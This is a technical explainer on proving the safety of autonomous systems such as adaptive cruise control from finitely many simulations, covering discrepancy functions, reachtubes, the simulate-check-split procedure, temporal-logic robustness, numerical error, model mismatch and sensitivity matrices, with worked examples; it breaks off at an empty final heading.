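# Verifying autonomous systems from simulations with bounds on how neighbouring trajectories diverge

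## How one simulation can stand for many

Simulation-driven verification methods aim to prove that a system such as a car, an aircraft or a robot stays out of forbidden states from every starting state in a given range. Simulation alone cannot prove this, because each run computes the system's behaviour from only one starting state. The methods add a bound on how far the motion from a nearby starting state can drift from the simulated motion. With this bound, one run covers a neighbourhood of starting states, and a finite number of runs can cover the whole range.

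One example is adaptive cruise control, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* as a test problem for competing verification tools. One car follows another, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The exact starting positions and speeds are unknown, but the front car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, moving at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along, moving at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a worked version of the problem by the developers of one tool, reduces this rule to one inequality, that the gap minus 1.4 times the following car's speed must be at least 10. At the least favourable start, the left side is 90 − 11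 − 1.4 × 30.2 = 36.7, so the rule is initially satisfied. The tools must determine whether it still holds as the front car brakes, for every combination of starting values.

An engineer can't test every case by simulation alone, because each uncertain quantity has a range containing infinitely many values. Testing ten values for each of the four quantities takes 10,000 runs, and the tested positions of the front car are still 2.2 metres apart. A finer grid narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Testing only the ends of the ranges can miss the worst case, which may lie in the middle. For example, ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees travels about 15% further than one thrown at either 30 or 60 degrees.

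The weakness of random starts is that they can miss rare failures. If one start in a thousand leads to a crash, 1,000 independent random runs have a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of missing all of those starts. More runs lower that chance, and statistical methods can bound the probability of what the sample missed. But Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that a region of small probability may extend far beyond the states that the sample suggests, and that rarely reached states can still break a safety rule. The developers of CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, therefore use random runs to look for violations and attempt a proof if they find none.

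One simulation can stand for many because a system's motion depends continuously on its starting state. Two cars that start 10 centimetres apart, at nearly the same speed and under the same laws of motion, do not end up 100 metres apart five seconds later. Suppose we can prove that any start within 10 centimetres of the simulated one leads to states within 50 centimetres of the simulated ones throughout the five seconds. If the simulated run always stays more than 50 centimetres from the forbidden states, none of those starts can lead to a forbidden state in that time.

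### Trajectories, reachable sets and tubes

The state of a system is a list of numbers that determines how it will move next. For the two cars, the list contains each car's position, speed and acceleration, six numbers in all. A differential equation, x' = f(x), gives the rate at which each number changes in state x. In the cruise-control problem, the position of each car changes at the rate v, its speed, and its speed changes at the rate a, its acceleration. Its acceleration changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term models air drag. A trajectory is a solution of the differential equation, and ξ(x,t) denotes the state at time t of a system that started in state x, so ξ(x,0) = x.

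Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, state the safety problem in terms of the function f, an initial set of states in which the system may start, an unsafe set of states it must never enter, and a time bound T. In an emergency-braking study by Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, the uncertain speeds and separations of two or three cars in one lane define the initial set, and the unsafe set consists of the states in which two cars are less than 2 metres apart. A proof covers only the time up to T, so a proof for 5 seconds does not show that the system is safe in the sixth.

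The reachable set consists of all states that trajectories from the initial set visit up to time T. The system is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set share no states. Computing the reachable set exactly is usually infeasible, since it would take infinitely many simulations, as *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes. Verification methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation shares no states with the unsafe set, the system is safe. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits.

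Tubes build an over-approximation from simulations. Each tube starts with a simulated trajectory from a state x and the ball of all states within distance δ of x. At each time t up to T, a second ball, centred on the simulated state ξ(x,t), is large enough to contain the state at time t of every trajectory that began in the first ball. These second balls form the tube, which much of the literature calls a "reachtube". Its radius may grow or shrink over time.

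The verifier covers the initial set with balls of radius δ and builds a tube for each. Because the initial set is bounded, finitely many balls are enough, however small δ is. Every allowed start lies in at least one ball, and its trajectory stays inside that ball's tube, so the tubes together contain the reachable set. The verifier therefore has only finitely many tubes to check against the unsafe set, even though there are infinitely many starts.

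A simulator returns only approximate states at separate instants, so the method must account for numerical error and for the gaps between samples. Fan and Mitra use solvers that return a sequence of small regions. These regions provably contain the true trajectory at the sampled times, and the convex hulls of consecutive regions contain it between those times. They then widen these regions instead of single points, and the same argument holds.

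### The discrepancy function

Everything now depends on the radius of the tube. A discrepancy function β supplies it. Given two starts x and y and a time t, it returns a number β(x,y,t), and it has to meet two conditions:

1. ‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ β(x,y,t) for all pairs of starts and all times, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.
2. For any fixed t, β(x,y,t) shrinks to zero as y approaches x.

The first condition ensures that the tube contains every trajectory from the starting ball, provided the tube's radius at each time t is the largest value of β(x,y,t) over all y in the ball. If a function failed this condition, a trajectory could leave the tube, and an unsafe system could be judged safe.

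The second condition lets tubes become as narrow as necessary. To see why the first is not enough, imagine cars that never leave a one-kilometre stretch of road. Two of them are never more than 1,000 metres apart, so for their positions the constant β = 1,000 meets the first condition perfectly. It is also useless, because a tube with a radius of a kilometre touches nearly everything, and splitting the initial set into smaller balls leaves the radius where it was. The second condition rules such functions out. If the reachable set clears the unsafe set by one metre, any tube whose radius stays below one metre misses the unsafe set too, and small enough starting balls will give such tubes. (How to choose and split the balls is the job of the verification algorithm.)

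The second condition concerns only the starting states, so neighbouring trajectories may keep drifting apart over time. For x' = x, the distance between two trajectories grows without limit, by the factor e^t, yet ‖x − y‖e^t is a valid discrepancy function.

Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Verification Using Simulation*, used a simulated trajectory to infer how nearby trajectories behave, which let them verify systems with finitely many runs. For linear systems that are safe or unsafe with some margin, they also bounded the number of runs in terms of the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, drew tubes around trajectories and defined an "expansion function", the smallest radius at each time that contains the neighbouring trajectories. They estimated it from the derivative of the trajectory with respect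 to its starting point. This estimate is exact for linear systems but has an error for nonlinear ones, so they acknowledged that their nonlinear results fell short of a formal proof. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, required a true upper bound instead and named it the discrepancy function. Their definition was slightly broader than the one above because it allowed measures of separation other than distance. They expected the user to supply the function with the model, much as a programmer annotates a loop with a property that every pass preserves.

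### The simplest bound, and why it is rarely good enough

One discrepancy function requires almost no knowledge of the system. Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the rates of change at any two states x and y in the region of interest differ by at most L times the distance between the states: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Let d(t) be the distance between the trajectories from x and y at time t. Each trajectory equals its start plus the accumulated rate of change, so

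ξ(x,t) = x + ∫₀ᵗ f(ξ(x,s)) ds,

and likewise for y. Subtract one equation from the other, take lengths and apply the Lipschitz condition under the integral:

d(t) ≤ d(0) + L ∫₀ᵗ d(s) ds.

Call the right-hand side R(t). Its derivative is L·d(t), which is at most L·R(t). So R grows no faster than a bank balance under continuous interest at rate L, and R(t) ≤ R(0)e^(Lt). Since d(t) ≤ R(t) and R(0) = d(0),

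‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ e^(Lt).

This last step uses Gronwall's inequality. The right-hand side meets both conditions because it bounds the distance between the trajectories and, at any fixed time, shrinks in proportion to the distance between their starting points.

The Lipschitz bound can be very loose, even for an equation as simple as x' = −x. Its trajectories are ξ(x,t) = x·e^(−t), which all decay towards zero. Trajectories that start at 1.0 and 1.1 reach 0.1353 and 0.1489 after 2 seconds, so the distance between them falls from 0.1 to 0.0135. The Lipschitz constant is 1, because the rates −x and −y differ by exactly as much as x and y do. The bound therefore allows a distance of 0.1 × e² = 0.739, about 55 times the true one, and this ratio grows with time.

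The loss happens where the derivation takes lengths. A Lipschitz constant measures how much the rates of change differ and ignores the direction of the difference, so x' = −x, which pulls trajectories together, and x' = x, which drives them apart, both have L = 1. For x' = x the bound is exact. For x' = −x it has to allow for a divergence that never comes. (Liu and colleagues work with a one-sided constant that keeps the direction and can be negative.)

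A loose bound is still valid, but it can require more simulations. Let the initial set for x' = −x be the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and the unsafe set everything above 2. No trajectory from the initial set exceeds 1.1. With the exact distance between trajectories, one run from 1.0 proves safety for any time bound T. With the Lipschitz bound, one run is still enough for T = 2, but T = 5 requires splitting the initial set into 8 equal pieces with a run for each, and T = 10 requires 1,102 pieces.

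The same bound is far too loose to be useful on the cruise-control problem, even for the front car alone, braking under a fixed command. If two of the car's states differ only in acceleration, by 1, their rates of change differ by 1 in the speed entry and by 2 in the acceleration entry, so L is at least √5, or about 2.24. Over 5 seconds, the factor e^(Lt) is then at least roughly 72,000. A tube that starts with a radius of 10 metres, to cover positions from 90 to 110, ends with a radius of more than 700 kilometres. Two trajectories that start 10 metres and 0.1 metres per second apart are actually at most 10.5 metres apart after 5 seconds.

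Duggirala and colleagues counted the simulations needed to verify a damped electrical circuit, whose oscillations die out. The circuit has two state variables and a Lipschitz constant of 2.92. The unsafe states lay between 1 and 1.2 time units after the start. By 1.2 time units, the Lipschitz bound allows a distance of 0.1 between trajectories to grow to 3.3. Proving the circuit safe took 70 simulations with that bound, but only 10 with either of two discrepancy functions that account for the damping.

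## Turning simulations into a safety verdict

Once a discrepancy function β is available, whether from the equations of motion or from simulation data, a verifier can reach a verdict by simulating, checking and splitting. Duggirala and colleagues set out the procedure, and Fan and Mitra use it with small changes:

1. Cover the initial set with balls of radius δ whose centres are allowed starts. One large ball is enough to begin with.
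2. Simulate from the centre of each ball up to time T.
3. Widen each simulated trajectory into a tube, with β supplying the radius.
4. Compare the tube with the unsafe set. If they share no states, accept the ball. If the simulated trajectory itself enters the unsafe set, stop and report its start as a counterexample. In any other case, replace the ball with balls of half the radius that cover the same starts, and return to step 2 with those.
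5. When no undecided balls remain, report that the system is safe.

A ball is undecided if its tube overlaps the unsafe set but its simulation stays outside it. Splitting only the undecided balls limits further simulation to the parts of the initial set that need it. Donzé and Maler measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, so their balls are boxes, and each split cuts a box into 2^n smaller ones for a system with n state variables. They also mention simulating in an order that keeps consecutive starting points far apart. The first few runs are then spread across the whole initial set, which helps to find any violation early.

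### A worked example

In a simple example, the system x' = x starts anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 and runs until T = 1, and every state from 3.5 upwards is unsafe. By time t, the distance between any two trajectories has grown by exactly a factor of e^t. One ball with centre 1.0 and radius 0.2 covers all the starting states. The simulation from 1.0 ends at e ≈ 2.718, where the tube around it has radius 0.2 × 2.718 ≈ 0.544, so the top of the tube is at 3.262. This is below 3.5, so one simulation is enough to prove safety.

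Now suppose that the best factor anyone has proved is e^(2t), which is valid but loose. The top of the tube at t = 1 is then the centre times e (2.7183) plus the ball's radius times e² (7.3891), and the verifier needs three rounds:

| Round | Centre | Ball radius | End of simulation | Top of tube | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.718 | 4.196 | split |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.446 | 3.185 | accept |
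| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.990 | 3.729 | split |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2.854 | 3.224 | accept |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 3.126 | 3.495 | accept |

The verdict is the same, but it takes five simulations instead of one.

If the unsafe states begin at 3.2 instead, the system is unsafe, because every start above about 1.177 ends beyond 3.2. Even with the exact factor, the verifier needs nine simulations to find a counterexample. In each round it accepts the lower half of the remaining interval and splits the upper half, until the ninth simulation, which starts at 1.1875, ends at 3.228.

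### Why the verdicts are true, and when they come

A method is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true, given its stated assumptions. This procedure is sound. When it splits a ball, the smaller balls cover everything the larger one did, so if the verifier reports "safe", the accepted balls still cover the initial set. Their tubes contain the whole reachable set, and none of them contains an unsafe state. The counterexamples are also genuine, since each is a trajectory that begins in an allowed state and enters the unsafe set.

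Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returns a verdict is also sound. The other theorem is relative completeness, which means that the procedure always reaches a verdict unless the system is safe with no margin. Its proof treats safe and unsafe systems separately.

Suppose first that the system is safe with a margin r > 0, meaning every reachable state is at least r away from every unsafe state. Each simulation begins in an allowed start, so all the states along it are reachable, and a tube whose radius stays below r misses the unsafe set. The verifier therefore succeeds if the radii fall below r after finitely many splits. The second condition on β is not quite enough to guarantee this, because a single δ has to work for all starts and all times up to T. Duggirala and colleagues ensure this by requiring β to be uniformly continuous. For a bound of the form ‖x −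 y‖·g(t), where g never exceeds G, any δ below r/G is small enough. In the example with the loose factor, r = 3.5 − 3.262 = 0.238 and G = 7.389, so any δ below 0.032 guarantees success. The verifier already succeeded at δ = 0.05 because the trajectory from 1.15 stays further from 3.5 than the one from 1.2.

Now suppose the system is unsafe, so some start y leads to an unsafe state z. The proof assumes the unsafe set is open, meaning that a small ball around z is also unsafe. The verifier can never accept a ball of starts that contains y, because its tube would contain z. So y always lies in an undecided ball, and as the balls shrink, their centres approach y. Trajectories depend continuously on their starts, so the simulation from one of these centres eventually passes close enough to z to enter the unsafe set, and the verifier reports it. If the unsafe set included its boundary and the worst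 trajectory only touched that boundary, the simulations could come ever closer without any of them entering the set.

The loop can run forever when a system is safe with no margin. Suppose x' = x with the same starts, and the unsafe states are all those strictly above 1.2e, the highest state that any trajectory reaches. No trajectory enters the unsafe set, so there is no counterexample. But with the loose factor, the tube around the topmost ball always rises above 1.2e, by δ(e² − e), or about 4.67δ. Each split halves this excess but never removes it, so the loop never ends. With the exact factor and exact arithmetic, the tube would end at exactly 1.2e and one run would prove safety, but any allowance for rounding would push the tube into the unsafe set again, and the loop would not end.

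Donzé and Maler avoid the endless loop by asking the user for a precision. When all the tubes are narrower than this precision and some still overlap the bad states, the procedure stops and returns "uncertain", with a list of the undecided starts. The trajectory from each listed start comes within the chosen precision of a bad state. If the tube radii are true bounds, the procedure always terminates, and it returns "safe" whenever the precision is finer than the distance between the reachable set and the bad states.

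Donzé and Maler's procedure can also return "uncertain" when the system is unsafe. They tried it on a linear system with 50 state variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. With the bad set's boundary in one position, one trajectory was enough to prove the system safe. After they moved the boundary by 0.1, the procedure returned "uncertain" after 25 trajectories at a precision of 0.1, and "unsafe" after 63 trajectories at a precision of 0.01.

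In theory, the procedure of Duggirala and colleagues has no "uncertain" verdict, but in practice their tool, C2E2, stops when the pieces of the initial set reach a size of 10⁻⁷ and reports that the system is not robust. Stopping at a fixed size is less informative than stopping at Donzé and Maler's precision, which directly measures how near the system comes to danger. A ball of radius 10⁻⁷ can still have a tube 48 units in radius if distances grow by a factor of e^20, so the ball's size is a poor guide to that nearness.

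Fan and Mitra's experiment with a robot arm gives an idea of what a small margin costs. The model is nonlinear and has four state variables. They fixed an initial set of diameter 0.2 and a time bound of 10 seconds, and then moved the boundary of the unsafe angles towards the angles that the arm reaches:

| Unsafe angles begin at | Verdict | Simulations | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
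| 3 | safe | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | safe | 9 | 0.61 |
| 2.18 | safe | 17 | 0.93 |
| 2.17 | safe | 29 | 1.43 |
| 2.15 | safe | 161 | 6.71 |
| 2.14 | unsafe | 45 | 2.00 |
| 2.13 | unsafe | 35 | 1.63 |
| 2.1 | unsafe | 1 | 0.27 |

The largest angle that the arm reaches must lie between 2.14 and 2.15. Lowering the boundary from 3 to 2.17 adds 24 simulations, but lowering it by another 0.02, close to that largest angle, adds 132. The count falls once the boundary is just below the largest angle, probably because a proof has to show that every ball is safe, whereas a counterexample needs only one unsafe trajectory.

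### Requirements that involve time

Some requirements constrain the order and timing of events, such as "if the temperature drops below 10 degrees, it must be back above 15 within two minutes." This requirement doesn't forbid any particular temperature, so there is no fixed unsafe set to check the tube against.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, handle such requirements by replacing the yes-or-no answer with a number. They illustrate the idea with two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they drop below −10. Both comply, but one of them only barely, and a little noise makes it fail. Their robustness value measures this difference. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and one computes it from the inside of the requirement outwards:

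- For a simple condition such as x < 3.5, take the distance from the current state to the boundary, with a minus sign if the condition fails.
- For "A and B" take the smaller of the two values, for "A or B" the larger, and for "not A" reverse the sign.
- For "always A" take the smallest value over the time window, and for "eventually A" the largest.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a trajectory has robustness value ε, every signal whose distance from it is always less than |ε| gets the same verdict. The verifier can therefore keep its loop and change only the comparison. If ε is positive and larger than the greatest radius of the tube, the verifier accepts the ball. If ε is negative, the simulated trajectory is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the ball.

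Suppose trajectories of x' = x must rise above 2 at some time up to T = 1 and always stay below 3.5. The trajectory from 1.0 ends at 2.718, so its value is 0.718 for "eventually above 2" and 0.782 for "always below 3.5". Its value for the whole requirement is the smaller of these, 0.718. With the exact growth factor, the tube from the earlier example has a radius of at most 0.544. This is less than 0.718, so one simulation proves the requirement for every start from 0.8 to 1.2. Even the trajectory from 0.8 ends above 2, at 2.175. A trajectory with a larger value tolerates a wider tube, so it needs fewer splits.

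Some conditions, such as the cruise-control rule, are given as formulas instead of distances. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the formulas in a requirement have Lipschitz constants, the robustness value has one too, where the distance between two signals is the largest distance between them at any time. The cruise-control formula, the gap minus 1.4 times the following car's speed, has the Lipschitz constant √(1² + 1² + 1.4²), or about 1.99. A robustness value of 4 is therefore enough for a tube of radius 2.

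The recipe can underestimate how robust a trajectory is. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is constantly 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal can move by 2 in either direction before it fails, but the recipe returns 1. An estimate that is too low never makes a "safe" verdict false, and usually leads only to some extra splitting. In bad cases, though, the verifier would go on splitting forever. For example, every signal satisfies "always at least 0 or at most 0", but the recipe returns 0 for any signal that passes through 0. Fainekos and Pappas show that the value of a satisfying trajectory is exact for requirements built only from simple conditions, "and" and "always", which include avoiding an unsafe set.

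The comparison also assumes the tube is as wide everywhere as at its widest point. In *Guaranteed Satisfaction of a Signal Temporal Logic Formula on Tubes*, Tillet, Besset and Alexandre dit Sandretto evaluate the requirement on the tube itself, though some cases remain undecided. In *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, Fainekos and Pappas consider linear systems with uncertain parameters. They combine the robustness value with approximate bisimulation relations, which bound how far apart two systems' behaviours can be.

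### Numerical error

The tube accounts for numerical error because it is built from the small regions that a validated solver, which bounds its own error, returns instead of exact states. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (Mitra, 2014) describes how to widen these regions. For each step, the method finds the largest value that β takes during the step for any start in the ball, then expands the region to include every state within that distance of it.

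Numerical error widens the tube by at most the diameter of the region. In the worked example, the top of the last tube was only 0.0045 below 3.5. If the solver could locate the end of that simulation only to within 0.01, the top would be at 3.505, and the verifier would have to split the ball once more, for a total of seven simulations. Shorter time steps shrink the regions, so enough computation can make this error small enough for the proof. Duggirala and colleagues note that relative completeness still holds on a computer with finite precision, as long as the system's margin is larger than that precision.

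Fan and Mitra allow for numerical error at every step. They compute a new growth rate b for each step of length τ, and a tube of radius Δ at the start of the step has radius (Δ + ε)e^(bτ) at the end, where ε bounds the diameter of the solver's regions. They add ε because the true state could be anywhere in the region where the step begins. Even if b is always zero, 1,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁶ add 0.001 to the radius, and a positive b magnifies the error added in earlier steps.

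The rigour of a verdict depends on the solver that produced the simulations. Duggirala and colleagues used a validated solver, VNODE-LP. Fan and Mitra's theorem also assumes a validated solver, but for their experiments, including the robot arm, they used Matlab's ordinary solver and took its error tolerance as the error bound. That tolerance controls only an estimate of the error, so the true error may exceed it. The verdicts for the robot arm may well be right, but they aren't proved in the sense of the theorem. Fan and Mitra left the use of rigorous solvers to future work.

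### The simulator and the machine

Even with a validated solver, the theorem applies only to the equations in the simulator. If a real car's brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, a proof that the simulated car stops in time doesn't show that the real car will.

A bound on the mismatch closes this gap. Suppose we know that the machine's state always stays within m of the simulated state when both begin from the same start. If the verifier widens every tube by a further m, the soundness proof also holds for the machine. In the worked example with the exact factor, the tube ends 0.238 below the unsafe states. A mismatch of 0.2 raises its top to 3.462, which is still safe, but a mismatch of 0.3 raises it to 3.562, which is in the unsafe region. Splitting doesn't help in the second case, because it narrows the part of the tube that comes from β but doesn't reduce m. The verifier can therefore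 prove the machine safe only if the simulated system is safe by a margin larger than m.

If the machine has a second, more detailed model, Mitra's procedure can bound how far the two models' outputs differ. It was originally meant to find how far an attack could push a control system from its normal behaviour, but it applies equally to a detailed model A and a simple model B. The procedure tries to prove that every output of A up to time T stays within a distance c of some output of B. It covers the initial sets of both models, builds tubes for both, and accepts a ball of A's initial states once its tube is close to one of B's tubes and both tubes are thin. If some tube of A is far from every tube of B, it reports a counterexample. Mitra proves that the procedure terminates when the true mismatch is less than c/2 or more than 2c, but it may run forever when the mismatch is in between.

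Tubes have to be thin because a trajectory in one tube and a trajectory in a neighbouring tube can be further apart than the tubes are. With Mitra's thresholds, when the outputs are the states themselves, a state in A's tube may be c away from the nearest state in B's tube, which may be another c/2 away from B's trajectory. Mitra states the resulting bound as c, but a cautious user would add 1.5c to the tubes. Mismatches also add up, so if A is within c of B, and B is within c′ of a third model, then A is within c + c′ of the third. In a chain of models, each simpler than the last, a proof for the simplest can therefore be extended to the most detailed if it has enough margin to cover the sum of the mismatches.

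Mitra's procedure needs a discrepancy function for each model, and nobody has the exact equations of a physical engine. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) measure the mismatch between a model and its implementation from their outputs alone. They give both the same starting conditions and inputs, and call the outputs (τ, ε)-close if every sample of either output has a sample of the other less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. The definition allows for differences in time because real hardware has delays and drifting clocks, and a sharp rise that comes a few milliseconds late would otherwise count as a large error.

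This closeness is a temporal requirement on the pair of outputs, so it has a robustness value. Abbas and colleagues use an optimiser to search for the starting state and input with the lowest value. A negative value means the two outputs are too far apart. They repeat the search with different values of ε to approximate the smallest ε for which the optimiser finds no such pair.

The first test used a controller for the air-fuel mixture in a car engine. The implementation used look-up tables, which the model replaced with polynomials. With τ = 0.01 and runs of 85 seconds, the smallest ε was between 0.7175 and 0.7183. This is a large mismatch, because one of the two outputs was the air-to-fuel ratio, scaled so that the ideal mixture is 1. A second test compared a simple model of an automatic transmission with a commercial engine model that has 56 states. It gave an ε of about 4.88 for an output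 that combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with vehicle speed in miles per hour. In both tests the "implementation" was itself a computer model, so neither number measures the distance to a physical engine.

A more basic difficulty with using such a number as the margin m is that a tube needs an upper bound on the mismatch, and the search establishes only a lower one. For the fuel controller, the search found outputs that were not close for ε = 0.7175, so the true mismatch is at least that large. It found none at 0.7183, which is evidence, but not proof, that the mismatch is no larger than 0.7183. Abbas and colleagues describe their method as a best effort with probabilistic guarantees. The chance of missing a violation tends to zero only as the search continues indefinitely. If an engineer widens the tubes by 0.7183, the resulting proof about the implementation depends on the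 assumption that the search missed nothing.

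## Estimating divergence with the sensitivity matrix

For the braking car, the Lipschitz bound gave a tube radius of more than 700 kilometres, although trajectories from neighbouring starts end about 10 metres apart. A solver can get a much closer figure if, while computing a trajectory, it also tracks how the state at each moment responds to a small change in the starting state. These sensitivities give the exact tube radius for linear systems but only an estimate for nonlinear ones. That estimate may be too small, and turning it into a true bound takes extra work.

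### The sensitivity equation

The sensitivity matrix s(t) is the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state, ∂ξ(x,t)/∂x. For a system with n state variables, it is an n × n matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which variable i at time t changes with the starting value of variable j. If the starting state changes by a small vector v, the state at time t changes by approximately s(t)v.

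The matrix obeys a differential equation of its own. A trajectory satisfies ∂ξ/∂t = f(ξ). Differentiate both sides with respect to the start x, swap the order of the two derivatives on the left, and apply the chain rule on the right:

s'(t) = J(t)s(t), with s(0) = I.

Here J(t) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, evaluated at the state ξ(x,t). The initial value is the identity matrix I because, at time zero, a change in the starting state changes the state by the same amount.

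The front car in the cruise-control problem has three state variables. Leaving out the small drag term makes its equations linear, so J has the same entries at every moment. After 5 seconds, the sensitivity matrix is:

| Change after 5 seconds | per metre of starting position | per m/s of starting speed | per m/s² of starting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| in position | 1 | 5 | 2.25 |
| in speed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
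| in acceleration | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Two trajectories that start 10 metres apart, with velocities that differ by 0.1 metres per second, therefore end 10 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.5 metres apart. The last entry is tiny, so a difference in acceleration almost disappears, a decay that the Lipschitz constant cannot reflect.

### Computing it alongside the simulation

J(t) depends on where the trajectory is, so the solver integrates the state and the sensitivities together. This takes n + n² equations for n variables, or 42 for the six variables of the cruise-control problem. Variables whose starting values are known need no column in the sensitivity matrix, so if only k starting values are uncertain, the solver needs n(k + 1) equations. A system with 50 variables, two of them uncertain at the start, needs 150 equations instead of 2,550.

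*CVODES* (Serban and Hindmarsh, 2003) describes the solver that Donzé and Maler used for this. The solver saves the most computation on stiff systems, in which some variables change much faster than others and a set of algebraic equations has to be solved at every step. The sensitivity equations are linearised copies of the original ones, so every column can reuse the matrix the solver has already prepared for the state. The solver doesn't need a formula for J, since the product of J and a column v is approximately (f(x + hv) − f(x))/h for a small h.

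The user also chooses whether the solver's error test covers the sensitivities. If it doesn't, the solver chooses its step sizes based only on the error in the state, and the tube radius may be less accurate than the simulation at its centre. The solvers in *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (2026) include the sensitivities in the test by default.

Finite differences avoid the extra equations. For each uncertain starting variable, the user runs one more simulation with that variable slightly changed, then divides the change in the result by the change in the variable. This works even with a black-box simulator, but the size of the change is hard to choose. For example, x' = x² has the trajectory x/(1 − xt) from a starting value x. From x = 1, the state at t = 0.5 is 2 and the sensitivity, 1/(1 − xt)², is 4. Moving the start by 0.1 gives an estimate of 4.44,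 and moving it by 0.01 gives 4.04. But if each simulation is accurate only to one part in a million, moving the start by a millionth can give an estimate anywhere from 0 to 8. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the stepsize dilemma.

Automatic differentiation doesn't require choosing a finite-difference step size. In its forward form, it replaces each number in the solver with a pair, written a + bε, that holds a value and its derivative. With the rule ε² = 0, ordinary arithmetic on these pairs also computes the derivatives. For x' = x², a crude solver might take one step of length 0.1 by adding 0.1x² to x. Starting from 1 + ε, the step gives 1 + ε + 0.1(1 + 2ε) = 1.1 + 1.2ε, so the new state is 1.1 and its sensitivity is 1.2. The technique requires access to the simulator's code. It gives the exact derivative of the solver's approximate solution, which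 isn't always close to the derivative of the true solution.

Ma, Dixit and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Automatic Differentiation and Continuous Sensitivity Analysis*, timed the three approaches on four models. They computed sensitivities to parameters, which is nearly the same problem as computing sensitivities to starting values. On a small predator-prey model, forward automatic differentiation took 174 microseconds, finite differences took 807, and the fastest version of the sensitivity equations took 429. On a stiff model of air pollution, the times were 12.2, 24.9 and 508 milliseconds, in the same order. Finite differences were narrowly the fastest on one larger stiff model. The sensitivity equations may have been so slow on the stiff models because the code passed the enlarged system to a general solver, apparently without using the shared matrix that CVODES exploits.

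Ma and colleagues recommend adjoint methods, which work backwards in time from a chosen output, for systems with more than about 100 equations and parameters combined. These methods compute the gradient of a single quantity efficiently, but they offer little help here because constructing a tube requires the whole sensitivity matrix at every time.

### From the matrix to a tube radius

Donzé and Maler's two theorems relate the sensitivity matrix s(t) to their expansion function, the smallest radius that contains all trajectories starting in a given ball. Both theorems use the norm ‖s(t)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

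The first theorem covers affine systems, those of the form x' = A(t)x + b(t). For a ball of starts with radius δ, the smallest valid tube radius at time t is exactly ‖s(t)‖δ. To see why, subtract the equations of two trajectories that start at x and y. The term b(t) cancels, so their difference d satisfies d' = A(t)d. The Jacobian of an affine system is A(t), so the vector s(t)(y − x) satisfies the same equation, and it also starts at y − x. The equation has only one solution from each start, which means that

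ξ(y,t) − ξ(x,t) = s(t)(y − x).

The longest such vector, over all y within δ of x, has length ‖s(t)‖δ. So ‖s(t)‖·‖x − y‖ is a discrepancy function, and it is the smallest multiple of ‖x − y‖ that is one. For x' = −x it shrinks like e^(−t), as the distance between trajectories does. Since A(t) doesn't depend on the state, the same matrix applies to every starting state, and the verifier needs to compute it only once however many balls it simulates.

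The choice of units matters in practice. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the norm is the largest row sum, which for the car is 1 + 5 + 2.25 = 8.25. But a ball with a radius of 10 metres in position then also has a radius of 10 metres per second in speed, far more than the problem allows. Rescaling each variable by its own uncertainty avoids this excess.

Donzé and Maler's system with 50 state variables is affine, so its tube radii are exact apart from the solver's error. They set A(t) = e^(−t)M − I, where M is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. The random term fades, after which the −I term makes all trajectories converge. Two variables start anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the other 48 start at 1. A state is bad if its first variable reaches a threshold d. (The paper prints the condition as x₁ ≤ d, but that would make every starting state bad.) Deciding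 whether the system can reach a bad state took one trajectory for d = 2.6 and 63 for d = 2.5.

Much of that effort comes from describing the spread by one number. A ball has the same radius in all 50 coordinates, so the variable that spreads most sets the radius for the first variable too. The first row of s(t) is enough to give the exact range of the first variable at each time, and the signs in that row identify the corner of the initial set from which that variable reaches furthest. In principle, one trajectory and its sensitivities would be enough to decide the verification question for either threshold.

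The second theorem shows that, for nonlinear systems whose f has continuous second derivatives, the true radius differs from ‖s(t)‖δ by at most Mδ² for some constant M (unrelated to the random matrix). The proof expands ξ(y,t) around x as a Taylor series. The linear term is s(t)(y − x), and the remaining terms have total norm at most M‖y − x‖². Halving the ball's radius δ therefore halves the estimated radius and cuts the bound on its error to a quarter.

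### Why the estimate is not a proof

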